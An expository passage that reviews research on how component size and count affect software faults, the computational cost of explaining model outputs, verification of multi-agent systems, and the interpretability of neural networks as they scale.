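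The comparison is memorable, but it misses something. A person who smokes less does not create more smokers, whereas a programmer who splits a component creates more components. If each component has three faults whatever its size, cutting one into ten would produce 30 faults in the same amount of code. Density is a sensible measure for that decision, because the amount of code stays fixed. Malaiya (2020), in *Module Size & Defect Density*, makes a related point: assuming that faults are independent of size already implies that density falls as size grows. His own model gives each module some faults from its interfaces, in addition to those that arise within it. If the interfaces contribute $a$ faults and the code contributes $bs + cs^2$, the density is

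$$\frac{a}{s} + b + cs$$

which is lowest at $s = \sqrt{a/c}$. A U-shaped curve can therefore be real, although a graph of density alone is poor evidence for one.

El-Emam and colleagues also tested whether faults become more likely only above some threshold size, as Hatton's memory theory implies. They studied classes, which are units of code that bundle data with the functions that act on it. Their data covered 83 classes from a telecommunications system, 174 from a communications framework and 69 from a word processor, and they recorded which classes had caused failures in actual use. For each measure of size, they fitted one model in which the probability of a fault rises steadily from the smallest class and another in which it starts to rise only at a threshold.

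Adding a threshold never significantly improved the fit. In two of the four comparisons, the best estimate of the threshold was the size of the smallest class in the data. This is good evidence against a threshold below which classes are safe, at least in these three systems, though the researchers note that all their classes might have been above the true threshold.

It is weaker evidence that programmers should split classes. In the communications framework, an extra 100 lines almost tripled the odds of a fault, according to the fitted slope. If a 50-line class has a 35% chance of being faulty, a 200-line class has a chance of about 73%. But four 50-line classes would include 1.4 faulty ones on average, compared with 0.73 for the single 200-line class. The large class might contain several faults, and the test did not count them, so it cannot show which design has fewer faults.

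This literature does not identify the best component size. *fault density*, a sceptical review, concludes that the U-shape came from one sloppy analysis, and that the other papers it covers found fault rates falling as modules grew. That pattern is consistent with a fixed overhead per component, but also with the statistical objection.

### How far a change can spread

MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2005), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, measured the connections between components, which module size does not capture, using a metric called propagation cost. To calculate it, an analyst lists a program's source files along two sides of a grid and marks each cell where one file depends directly on another. The analyst then marks the cells where one file depends on another through a chain of other files. Propagation cost is the share of cells that are marked.

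Suppose three files each depend on a fourth. With no chains of dependencies, 3 of the 16 cells are marked, and the propagation cost is 19%. If the three dependencies form a chain instead, 6 cells are marked and the propagation cost is 38%. Adding a dependency from the end of the chain back to its start lets every file reach every other and itself, which raises the propagation cost to 100%. The system still has four files and has gained only one direct dependency.

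MacCormack and colleagues compared the Linux operating system, which was developed as an open-source project, with the Mozilla web browser, which began as a company's proprietary product. Linux was more modular than the first version of Mozilla. Developers then redesigned Mozilla to make it more modular, and it surpassed Linux. Comparing Mozilla before and after the redesign is more useful than comparing it with Linux, because a browser and an operating system do different jobs. The redesign suggests that a program's function does not make a tangled structure unavoidable.

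Propagation cost is a share of a program's files, so it depends on the program's size. If each file can reach 20 others, propagation cost is about 20% in a program of 100 files and 2% in a program of 1,000, although a reader starting from any one file has just as much to trace in both. The measure is therefore best for comparing programs of similar size, and it cannot by itself show whether programs become harder to understand as they grow.

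Sturtevant (2013), in *System design and the cost of architectural complexity*, studied eight versions of one software company's product. Differences in architectural complexity (a lack or breakdown of modules and hierarchy) could account for a 50% drop in developers' productivity and a threefold increase in defect density.

Cai, He and colleagues, in *Understanding Architectural Complexity, Maintenance Burden, and Developer Sentiment*, examined 1,252 projects at Google. In projects with a higher propagation cost, a larger share of the code developers wrote fixed bugs and a smaller share added features. Google had also tried measures of complexity within single files, but its internal studies found that these did not match what developers thought of the code.

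That contrast supports the view that connections between components matter separately from the components. However, the main result is a correlation. Cai and colleagues point out that a project may shift towards bug-fixing because it has gained users, who report more bugs, or because its planned features are finished.

### Faults as a sign of misunderstanding

Almost all of this evidence concerns faults or the work of fixing them, not how hard a system is to understand. The two should be related, because a programmer who misunderstands a connection will often introduce a fault. But *impact of function size on number of reported faults* (2020) observes that somebody experiences a fault only if the code contains a mistake and somebody runs it in a way that exposes the mistake. A clear but heavily used component can therefore have more reported faults than a confusing one that hardly anybody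 uses.

Uneven testing also distorts fault counts. El-Emam and colleagues suspected that the larger classes in their systems had more faults partly because developers could not test them as thoroughly. Such gaps in test coverage could arise even if every line were easy to read.

Cai and colleagues came closer to measuring difficulty when they surveyed developers about how much technical debt (the accumulated cost of earlier shortcuts) or overly complicated code had hindered them in the past three months. Developers who spent more of their effort on new features felt less hindered. But the survey question doesn't separate trouble understanding code from trouble changing it, since a developer may understand tangled code and still need a week to change it safely.

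Faults are an even worse guide to how well people understand a component when developers train it rather than write it. A fault in a hand-written function usually means that somebody misunderstood something. But a trained network can give correct answers for years, with no recorded faults, without anybody understanding how it produces them.

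## How the number and size of components change the cost of computing an explanation

Researchers can compare kinds of model by how long a computer would need to explain their answers. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) did this in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. Under their definition of computational interpretability, decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks with respect to a question if a computer can answer it quickly for every tree but not for every network. They do not claim that this is the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions refer to human readers. They wanted to know whether common beliefs, such as that linear models are easier to interpret than deep networks, match differences in computing time.

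### Explaining one answer

Suppose a model uses three yes/no features to decide whether to shut down a pump: a leak, high pressure and high temperature. It shuts the pump down if there is a leak, or if pressure and temperature are both high. One day all three features are "yes", so the model shuts the pump down.

The leak alone is a sufficient reason for this answer, because it guarantees a shutdown whatever the other features are. High pressure and high temperature together are also a sufficient reason. High pressure alone is not sufficient, because the pump would keep running if there were no leak and the temperature were low.

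A minimum change is the smallest set of features someone would have to alter to get a different answer. Here it has two features, the leak and either the pressure or the temperature. Fixing only the leak would leave the pump off.

With three binary features, a computer can try all eight possible inputs, but with 100 there are about $10^{30}$, so it needs a method that doesn't try every one.

A computer can explain a decision tree's answer by checking the tree's leaves, the endpoints where inputs end up. To find a minimum change, it counts how many of the input's features would have to change to reach each leaf that gives the other answer, and takes the lowest count. To check a sufficient reason, it looks for a leaf with the other answer that an input with the fixed features could still reach. If there is none, the reason is sufficient. For a tree with 1,000 leaves, either task takes at most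 1,000 short comparisons, even if there are 100 features.

Linear models have a different shortcut. A linear model adds up a weight for each feature that is present and outputs "yes" if the total reaches a threshold. To find the fewest changes that would alter the answer, a computer can rank the features by how far changing each one would move the total toward the threshold, then change them in that order until the answer changes.

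Barceló and colleagues proved that finding a minimum change is NP-hard for neural networks. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly verify a proposed solution, even if finding one is slow. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Almost all experts believe NP-hard problems have no fast method. Checking a sufficient reason in a network is similarly hard, except that a computer can quickly verify a counterexample rather than a proposed solution.

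Whether a linear model or a decision tree is more interpretable depends on the question, even on this narrow definition. Finding the *smallest* sufficient reason is easy for a linear model but NP-hard even for a single decision tree, which is considered the most readable kind of model. Counting how many inputs would give the same answer is easy for a tree but hard for a linear model.

### When simple models vote

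Bassan and colleagues applied the definition to ensembles and found that checking a sufficient reason and finding a minimum change are both easy for one tree or one linear model, but hard when many trees or many linear models vote. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, likewise conclude that some explanations require too much computation to be practical, even for models whose workings are completely open to inspection.

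The reason is that a vote can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose three small trees each recognise one dangerous combination of readings, such as "valve A open, valve B closed, pump 4 running". Engineers want an alarm if any of the three combinations occurs, but a majority of three trees would require two. If they add two trees that always vote "yes", a majority is three votes out of five, so one dangerous combination is enough to trigger the alarm. In general, $n$ combinations need $n-1$ extra trees.

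To determine whether the alarm would sound whatever the readings were, a computer has to find out whether any set of readings triggers none of the rules. With three readings per rule, this is a version of the satisfiability problem, a standard NP-complete problem. Avoiding one rule may require valve A to be closed, which may trigger another rule.

Each tree in this construction uses at most three questions, so an observer can easily understand any one of them, but keeping the components small does not make an explanation of the whole system easier to compute. Bassan and colleagues proved that the same holds for all five kinds of explanation they studied, and they conclude that the difficulty comes from the voting rather than the size of the components.

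Keeping the *number* of trees small does help. Every input ends at one leaf in each tree, so a computer can go through all combinations of one leaf per tree, discard the contradictory ones and count the votes in the rest. For $k$ trees with $m$ leaves each, there are

$$m^k$$

combinations. With 10 leaves per tree, that is 1,000 combinations for 3 trees and $10^{20}$ for 20. A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would finish the 3 trees at once and need over 3,000 years for the 20.

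The formula also shows why deep trees are the better choice. With the same total of 300 leaves, three trees with 100 leaves each have $10^6$ combinations, while thirty trees with 10 leaves each have $10^{30}$.

### Why two linear models are enough

Bassan and colleagues proved that computing an explanation is unmanageable even for a system of two linear models. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target.

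In one example, five crates weigh 12, 19, 27, 35 and 41 kg, and each crate has a feature that records whether it is on a lorry. One linear model votes "yes" if the load is under 66 kg, and another votes "yes" if it is over 66 kg. If the load weighs exactly 66 kg, both models vote "no", so the result is "no". Any other load gets one vote each way, and a tie counts as "yes" in this setup.

The result is therefore always "yes" exactly when no selection of crates weighs 66 kg. Here the crates weighing 12, 19 and 35 kg add up to 66 kg, so the result is not always "yes". If the target were 65 kg, no selection would match it and the result would always be "yes". Five crates allow 32 selections, but 50 allow about $10^{15}$, and deciding whether any selection matches the target, a problem called subset-sum, is NP-complete.

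A tree with ten leaves can sort inputs into only ten groups, whereas a linear model with 50 binary features may produce a different total for each of the roughly $10^{15}$ possible inputs. This is why explaining a combination of two linear models can take so much more computation than explaining a combination of two trees.

However, subset-sum is only hard if the numbers have many digits. If they are small whole numbers, a computer can list the totals it can reach with the first crate, the first two crates and so on, and the list stays short. The same method works for two linear models with small whole-number weights, if the computer tracks both totals. It fails for a vote of many linear models, because each model can encode one of the alarm rules with weights of only 1 and −1.

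A single neural network is already hard to explain. Combining several networks by vote does not move the task into a harder complexity class, because a computer can quickly rewrite the vote as one larger network. Explaining fifty networks can still take many times longer than explaining one, since tasks in the same class can differ greatly in running time.

### A case that gets harder and then easier

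Combining these results gives an example in which the difficulty of computing an explanation neither always rises nor always falls as the number of trees grows. Suppose designers can use $N$ questions about yes/no features and must decide how many trees to divide them among.

Checking a sufficient reason and finding a minimum change are easy when one tree contains all $N$ questions. A set of $N/3$ trees with three questions each, plus trees that always vote "yes", can encode the alarm rules, and both tasks are then hard.

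If they build $N$ trees with one question each, both tasks are easy again. Let $x$ be 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. A tree that votes $b$ when the feature is present and $a$ when it is absent contributes

$$a + (b-a)x$$

to the count. Adding up these contributions gives a constant plus a weight for each feature, which is just one linear model. The computer can then rank the features as before.

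Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, describe the same pattern for the minimum change. For one tree, finding it takes time proportional to the number of leaves. For a vote of one-question trees, it takes little more than the time needed to sort the features. They cite an earlier proof that the problem becomes hard once the trees in a vote are two questions deep.

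| Model | Check a sufficient reason, or find a minimum change | Find the smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | Easy | Hard |
| A fixed number of trees | Easy | Hard |
| Any number of trees | Hard | Harder still |
| Any number of one-question trees, yes/no features | Easy | Easy |
| One linear model | Easy | Easy |
| Two linear models | Hard | Hard |
| Five linear models | Hard | Harder still |
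| One neural network, or a vote of several | Hard | Harder still |

("Harder still" means that the problem would probably remain hard even for a machine that could solve any problem in NP instantly.)

This curve is the reverse of the one in the illustrative cost model, where intermediate sizes were easiest. However, a vote of one-question trees cannot do everything that a single tree can. It cannot sound an alarm when exactly one of two valves is open, because no linear rule can, whereas a single tree with three questions can. So although the number of questions stays fixed, the function does not, and the system becomes easy to explain partly because it can do less.

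Whether the simplest cases are easy also depends on how the size of a change is measured. Wang and colleagues show that if the features are numbers, and the aim is to minimise the total distance they move instead of how many of them move, the problem is NP-complete even for a vote of one-question trees.

Adding trees alone could never produce such a curve. Adding one tree that always votes "yes" and one that always votes "no" doesn't affect the outcome, so in the worst case a vote of 22 trees is at least as hard to explain as a vote of 20. Much the same is true of depth in networks. Barceló and colleagues proved, assuming a conjecture in complexity theory, that a minimum change is harder to find in networks with 36 layers than in networks with 6. They showed that a gap exists, but the deeper networks could not have been easier in the worst case, because extra layers can simply copy what they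 receive. In general, worst-case difficulty cannot fall as a system grows if the added components can be ones that have no effect.

### Worst cases and ordinary models

An NP-hard problem has some instances that no known method solves quickly, but explaining a random forest (a set of trees that each learned from a different sample of the data and vote on the answer) trained on hospital records may not be one of them. According to *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026), the methods that can handle the most trees translate the forest into logical formulas and run a general-purpose solver on them. Such solvers can be fast on some problems with millions of variables and impractically slow on other, much smaller ones. The theorems therefore rule out a method that is always fast, but they don't show how often computing an explanation would be noticeably slow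 in practice.

An investigator might instead settle for a set of features that *usually* fixes the answer, but finding the best such set is no easier. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that for tree ensembles and neural networks it is hard in an even stronger sense than NP-hardness. Testing one proposed set, however, takes little computation. A computer can fix those features, fill in the rest at random 10,000 times and estimate, to within about one percentage point, how often the answer stays the same. If only one load in $10^{15}$ gave the lorry exactly the wrong weight, this test would almost certainly miss it. That matters if the investigator wants a guarantee rather than a typical explanation.

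Voting is about the simplest way to combine components. Bassan and colleagues note that their hardness results also apply to systems in which another model combines the answers, provided that this model could act as a majority vote. The results for easy cases may not apply to such systems. In all these systems, the components work on the same input without responding to each other.

### Checking every joint state

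Components that exchange messages and wait for one another can fail in ways that appear only after a particular sequence of events. Engineers who need a guarantee use formal verification, in which a computer proves that a system obeys a rule, for instance that two agents never write to the same file at once. The method in Clarke, Emerson and Sistla's *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems* (1986) examines a graph of everything the system could do, in time proportional to the graph's size.

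The trouble is how fast the graph grows. A joint state specifies what every component is doing at one moment. If each of $n$ components can be in $k$ states, there are up to

$$k^n$$

joint states. Suppose an agent can be idle, reading, writing, waiting or finished. Ten such agents have about 9.8 million joint states, which a computer can examine. Fifty have about $9 \times 10^{34}$, which it can't. Computer scientists call this state explosion. Siegel and Avrunin say that no method avoids it completely, and that every practical method pays a price in accuracy or in the range of systems it covers.

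One such method is compositional verification, in which engineers prove properties of each component separately and then combine the proofs. In its assume-guarantee form, they prove that a component behaves in a certain way as long as its neighbours meet stated assumptions, and then prove that the neighbours meet them. This would have caught the error in the chemical plant report, because the drafting model's assumption that figures arrive in kilograms conflicts with the search model's guarantee that they leave in tonnes.

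Summarizing the other agents can greatly reduce the computation. If each agent has five states, and a four-state summary captures everything about the other agents that matters to it, the computer has $5 \times 4 = 20$ joint states to examine per agent. Fifty agents require examining 1,000 joint states, as well as proving that the summaries are accurate.

Someone still has to find those summaries, which are short only if the interfaces are narrow. Engineers must also avoid circular reasoning. If agent A behaves well only while B does, and B only while A does, both could misbehave from the start. Engineers usually solve this by proving that both start well and that each will behave well at the next step if the other has behaved well so far.

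This gives some precise support to Drexler's view that narrow interfaces let people reason about a system one component at a time. It also shows that joint training would make such reasoning harder, because an engineer can't easily write down assumptions about messages that nobody can read.

### Proving a rule for every size

A proof that a rule holds for fifty agents does not show that it holds for fifty-one. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can always decide, from a description of one component and a rule, whether the rule holds for any number of copies. *Practical Livelock Analysis in Parameterized Unidirectional Rings* (2026) describes this result as the general barrier in the field.

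A row of simple components can act as a computer's memory, with one symbol stored in each, and a longer row can run a longer computation. Asking whether a row of any length ever reaches the state "finished" is therefore the same as asking whether a program ever halts, which Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide in general. A computer can check each particular length, but it might check a million lengths without finding one that reaches "finished", even though the next one does.

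For some systems, checking a rule at small sizes is enough to prove that it holds at every size. Emerson and Namjoshi (1995), in *Reasoning about Rings*, studied identical components that sit in a ring, pass a token in one direction, and can take certain actions only while holding it. They proved that if a rule about every pair of components, such as "no two write at once", holds in rings of up to four components, it holds in rings of any size. The largest size that needs checking, here four, is called the cutoff.

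Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013), in *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems*, explain why such a small number can be enough. For any two chosen components, the others matter only in whether the token has to pass through any of them on its way from one to the other. In a ring, one stand-in on each side represents this, making four components in all. For rules about $k$ components at a time, the cutoff is $2k$ in a ring, but only $k+1$ if every component can pass the token to every other or if they all pass it through a hub.

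If each component has ten states, rings of two, three and four components have at most 11,100 joint states between them. Checking those states is enough to determine whether the rule holds for a ring of 1,000 components, which has up to $10^{1000}$ joint states. Verifying the system therefore gets harder up to four components, but no harder beyond that. The proof covers every possible run, unlike a forecast based on the average behaviour of a large population.

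A small change to a system can eliminate its cutoff. Aminof and colleagues report that the problem becomes undecidable again if the token carries a single bit of information, such as "yes" or "no". In networks of arbitrary shape, it also becomes undecidable if components can choose which direction to send the token. A simple layout doesn't guarantee a cutoff either. *On Parameterized Verification Over Tree Topologies* (2026) considers programs that start other programs, such as a web scraper that launches a new process for each link. It notes that checking safety is undecidable for trees of processes, and even for processes in a row, without further restrictions such as a limit on the tree's depth.

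Some larger classes of system can still be checked. *Automatic Verification of Parameterized Synchronous Systems*, by Emerson and Namjoshi, shows that an algorithm can decide whether a property holds for one controller and any number of identical users that all move in step, although it may take very long in the worst case. *All for the Price of Few*, by Abdulla, Haziza and Holík, presents a method that searches for a cutoff while checking the system, so nobody needs to prove one in advance. *Complete Local Reasoning About Parameterized Programs Over Topologies*, by Cheng and Farzan, shows that a set of local proofs can cover every size at once, under reasonable assumptions about how components are connected.

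Like the controller and its users, a team of language-model agents has one lead and many identical workers. But the workers' messages run to thousands of words, and a worker's possible states include everything it might have read so far. If adding one bit to a token is enough to eliminate a cutoff, there is little reason to expect one for such a team. Engineers could still prove a rule about the software around the agents, such as that only the agent holding a lock can write to a file. The proof could hold for any number of agents because it would not depend on what they write.

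## Whether a larger single network is harder to read

Each agent in such a team runs on a neural network, which is itself a system of many small components, most of them called units. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number, usually replacing a negative total with zero. Units sit in layers, and each layer works on the output of the layers before it.

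Language models also have attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. A head computes a query for the current word, and a key and a value for each earlier word. The more closely an earlier word's key matches the query, the more of that word's value the head copies to the current word. In "The pump failed because it overheated", for example, a head might copy information about the pump to the word "it".

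To find the circuit that produces a behaviour, researchers disable units and attention heads, or replace their outputs with those from a different input, and check whether the behaviour changes.

One unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, and it is not obvious how that changes with the network's size. If every unit stood for only one thing, a network with twice as many units would take roughly twice as long to catalogue.

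### Why one unit does several jobs

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks, but they thought it very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks.

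In the notation of Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of later research, the activity of a layer is a sum

$$h = f_1w_1 + f_2w_2 + \dots + f_dw_d$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is the direction that represents it. Suppose every direction has length 1. A later layer that measures $h$ along the first direction gets

$$w_1\cdot h = f_1 + \sum_{i\neq 1} f_i\,(w_1\cdot w_i)$$

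The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It is always zero if the directions are all perpendicular, but a layer with $m$ units can have at most $m$ perpendicular directions.

Interference does little harm if features are rare. Suppose a network stores two features in one number, which goes up when a text is in French and down when it mentions a dog. A later unit that ignores negative numbers can detect French, and one that flips the sign first can detect dogs. They fail only when a text has both features, which happens in 0.01% of texts if each feature occurs independently in 1%. But someone who inspects the number will find French and dogs mixed together for no apparent reason.

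If the number of features stays the same, a wider layer has more room to keep them apart. When feature directions are spread evenly in a layer of width $m$, the average squared overlap between two of them is $1/m$, so doubling the width halves it. But a wider layer can also store more features. In theory, if only a few features are active at once, the number a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. Superposition alone therefore doesn't predict whether a larger network is harder to read. That depends on whether the network uses the extra room to separate existing features or to store new ones.

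Counting the units that respond to several features will not settle whether a larger network is harder to read. Shi and colleagues point out that a unit can respond to several features even when their directions are perpendicular, if those directions don't line up with individual units. A unit can also respond to several features in a network with plenty of spare room, because random starting weights may place those features on the same unit.

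### Olah's curve

Chris Olah conjectured that networks become harder to understand, then easier, then harder again as they become more capable. Hubinger (2019) described the idea in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* after long discussions with Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. In this view, the simplest models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. Concepts become crisper as models improve further, up to about human-level performance. Beyond that, they stay crisp but become increasingly alien to people.

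Hubinger suspected that the last part of the curve reflects the limits of a human overseer. He thought understanding might level off or keep improving if AI systems helped the overseer.

Olah gave the examples behind the curve in a comment on the forum post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*. A network that classifies handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer, since it just has one weight for each pairing of a pixel with a digit. Adding one hidden layer makes it very hard to understand. Large convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet, a 2012 network that classifies photographs, is noticeably clearer, and InceptionV1, from 2014, is clearer still.

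Olah told readers not to take the graph too seriously. He had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 as "a vague intuition", and his observations were neither rigorous nor systematic. He also offered several other explanations for the pattern. For instance, small datasets may lead networks to memorise oddities, which would make the digit networks confusing regardless of their size.

The examples are also weaker evidence about size than they seem. InceptionV1 is a stronger model than AlexNet, with more layers and higher accuracy, but it has only about 7 million weights, compared with AlexNet's 60 million or so. If InceptionV1 is easier to understand, the reason cannot be that it has more weights.

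The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubted that the curve applies to language models. Very small image networks are hard to interpret, but he and others had found one-layer language models fairly easy to interpret, and easier than large ones. The post's author replied that one-layer models might belong with linear regression at the clear start of the curve, while current large models are still in the confusing middle.

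That reply could be right, but it makes the curve very hard to test, because either result would fit. If larger models are harder to understand, they are entering the valley, and if they are easier to understand, they are leaving it. Researchers would have to say in advance where each model lies on the curve to learn anything from comparing them.

Olah thought superposition was the main reason language models are hard to understand, because their features tend to occur more rarely than those in image models. Rare features interfere least when a network stores them on top of each other. His image examples may therefore be a poor guide to language models.

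Another commenter suggested changing what the curve measures. People can understand nearly everything a tiny language model does, but it does very little. As models grow, the share of their abilities that people understand could keep falling even as the number rises.

### The test on image networks

In a 2023 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, people predicted which images would activate individual units in nine networks. The smallest network was InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, and the largest had 89 million parameters, 13 times as many. Some networks had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers thought that scale might make units easier to understand, partly because a larger network could have enough units to represent each feature with its own.

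In a study of more than 1,900 people, none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most modern designs were slightly harder. The networks' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%, but had no visible relationship with how well people could predict their units' responses from photographs.

This is evidence against the rising part of Olah's curve, at least beyond GoogLeNet. It doesn't contradict his claim that GoogLeNet is clearer than AlexNet, because the experiment did not include AlexNet. The experiment also left out the largest vision model of the time because its developers had not released it.

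The scores of about 80% depended on test images with extreme activations. In a follow-up with two of the networks, the researchers drew the test images from around the 99th percentile instead. People guided by computer-generated images, rather than photographs, then did little better than chance.

An average over a whole network can also hide differences between its layers. In the two networks trained on 400 million images, units in later layers were easier to interpret than units in early ones. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that large datasets might make later layers easier to interpret but early layers harder.

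A larger network can be harder to understand as a whole even if its individual units are just as interpretable, because there are more of them to examine. The researchers estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Testing a network with ten times as many units would cost about ten times as much, and investigators would still have to work out how the units interact.

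### A circuit in a model with 70 billion parameters

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether methods developed on small language models still worked on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, but only how it finds and prints the letter of the correct answer after working out which answer is correct.

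Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one block of ordinary units, which makes 5,200 components in total. The researchers measured how strongly each component directly pushed the model towards the correct letter. Just 45 of them, fewer than 1%, supplied 80% of the push.

To check this, they ran the model on one question and replaced the outputs of those 45 components with the outputs from another question. The model then mostly gave the correct letter for the other question. So the last stage of the circuit was no harder to find than in much smaller models, and the existing methods needed little change.

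It was harder to understand what the components did. Some heads attend to the label of the correct answer and make the model more likely to output it. The researchers guessed that these heads represent a position in a list, such as "the third item", in which case the letters should not matter. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, their simplified account recovered only a third to a half of the heads' effect. Part of the mechanism seems to be specific to the usual four letters.

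Lieberum and colleagues also had no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. They counted each block of ordinary units as one component, although its many units may be doing different things. The figure of 45 would be much larger if they had counted units individually.

The study cannot show whether the circuit became harder to understand as the model grew, because smaller versions do not have it. When asked for a letter, the version with 7 billion parameters was right 26% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the full model was right 68% of the time. Growth therefore gave investigators a new behaviour to explain.

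Newer methods trace features instead of heads, but still leave much unexplained. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which researchers drew graphs of how features in a language model influence each other. The researchers felt they had gained a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those, the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism.

A test from May 2026 measured how much such graphs help with prediction. A language model had to predict which of several similar features would change an answer in a particular way. Its error was scored on a scale where perfect ranking gives 0 and random guessing gives 0.5. When the model was given only examples of what activated each feature, its average error was 0.457. When it was also given the words and later features that each one affected, the error fell to 0.355, still closer to random guessing than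 to perfect ranking.

### Counting the heads that matter

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared models of different sizes: three Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion. For each task, he removed attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until performance had fallen by 80%. The more removals this takes, the more spread out the task's circuit is.

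The first task was to complete a sentence about two people with the right name. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John gives a mango to someone, the answer is Mary. The second, called induction, was to continue a random sequence in which part of an earlier pattern had reappeared. The third was to recall facts, such as the capital of France. Venkatesh tested recall on facts that all the models in a family answered correctly and separately, for each model, on all the facts that model answered correctly.

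| Heads removed for 80% damage | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing names | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Induction | over 20 | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Facts the whole family answers | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Facts each model answers | 135 | 36 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that models do not simply get harder to interpret as they grow, and that the design of their attention heads matters more than size. As the Pythia models get larger, the number of heads on the shared facts falls from 135 to 50 and then rises to 93. On each model's own facts, it falls to 4.

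The smallest Pythia model cannot do the induction task, so its entry of "over 20" means only that removing 20 heads made no real difference to a model that was already failing. That leaves two Pythia models to compare, which is too few to show the shape of a curve or to treat induction as an exception.

How spread out a model's recall appears can depend more on the choice of questions than on the model's size. The largest Pythia model needed 93 removals on the 84 shared facts but only 4 on the 357 facts it could answer itself.

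The trend also depends on whether researchers count the heads removed or calculate their share of all the heads in the model. On shared facts, the number removed falls and then rises as the model grows, while the share falls throughout. The smallest Pythia model loses 135 of its 144 heads (94%), the middle model loses 13%, and the largest loses 93 of its 1,024 (9%).

#### Shared keys and values

Pythia uses standard attention, in which every head has its own query, key and value. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key and one value. If a layer has $h$ query heads and $n$ shared key-value heads, each shared head serves

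$$r = \frac{h}{n}$$

query heads. The largest Qwen2.5 model has 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads per layer, so each shared head serves 7. Developers adopted this design to save memory, and Venkatesh notes that most leading models already use it or something similar.

He argues that sharing creates a bottleneck, because disabling one key-value head disrupts every query head that depends on it. That is plausible, but it also means one removal in Qwen2.5 can disable many more query heads than one removal in Pythia. On the induction task, the 2, 6 and 6 removals from the Qwen2.5 models could disable as many as 14, 36 and 42 query heads. Counted by query heads, the two larger Qwen2.5 circuits would be no more concentrated than Pythia's.

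The sharing may not be the cause of the difference. The two families also differ in their training data, their training methods and how they divide text into tokens, as Venkatesh acknowledges. For the recall task, he also used different formats, giving Pythia sentences to complete and Qwen2.5 questions to answer. To isolate the effect of sharing, someone would have to train matched models with and without it.

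The result for factual recall in the smallest Qwen2.5 model is also uncertain, because the table lists one removal but the text lists eight. This affects one of the main claims, that recall suddenly collapses into a single bottleneck between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. If eight is right, the circuit became more concentrated as the model grew, but if one is right, it was equally concentrated in all three models and only moved from the fifth layer to the first.

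Eight seems more likely. Removing all 28 heads in the first and fifth layers still left the smallest model with an accuracy of 12.7%, and it would be odd if removing a single head lowered accuracy about as much.

#### Damage and understanding

In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head is in the first layer, both for names and for facts. All later layers depend on the first, so removing a head there may do general damage even if that head has no specific role in recalling names or facts.

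For comparison, Venkatesh removed random heads from the middle layers, and this did no harm. This shows that not every head is critical, but not that the critical head is specific to the task. A better check would be to remove the critical head and measure how well the model predicts ordinary text. If the model fails at that too, the head is not a circuit for completing names or recalling facts in any useful sense.

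Even a bottleneck may be hard to understand. Lieberum and colleagues found the heads that chose the correct letter but could only partly explain what those heads represented. A single head that takes part in recalling every fact could store many features in superposition, so it might be harder to interpret than fifty heads with narrower jobs. The number of removals measures where a computation is vulnerable, which helps researchers find it, but not how hard it is to explain.

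### Models trained to use named concepts

Developers can try to make a network readable by design instead of explaining it once it is finished, for example by dividing it into experts, removing most of its connections, or training it to use human-named concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), at the company Guide Labs, took the last approach in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They labelled over a trillion tokens of text with a library of more than 33,000 concepts, and trained language models to pass their predictions through a concept module.

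The module sits between the main network and the layer that chooses the next word. It splits the network's output into a part $\hat{k}$ made of concepts from the library, a part $\hat{u}$ made of further concepts that the model discovered in training, and a remainder $\varepsilon$. The score for any word $y$ is then exactly

$$\ell_y = \hat{k}\cdot W_y + \hat{u}\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

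where $W_y$ is the list of output weights for that word. An observer can therefore calculate how much each concept contributed to the choice.

Madsen and colleagues trained models of two types with computing budgets that varied about a thousandfold, and measured four things:

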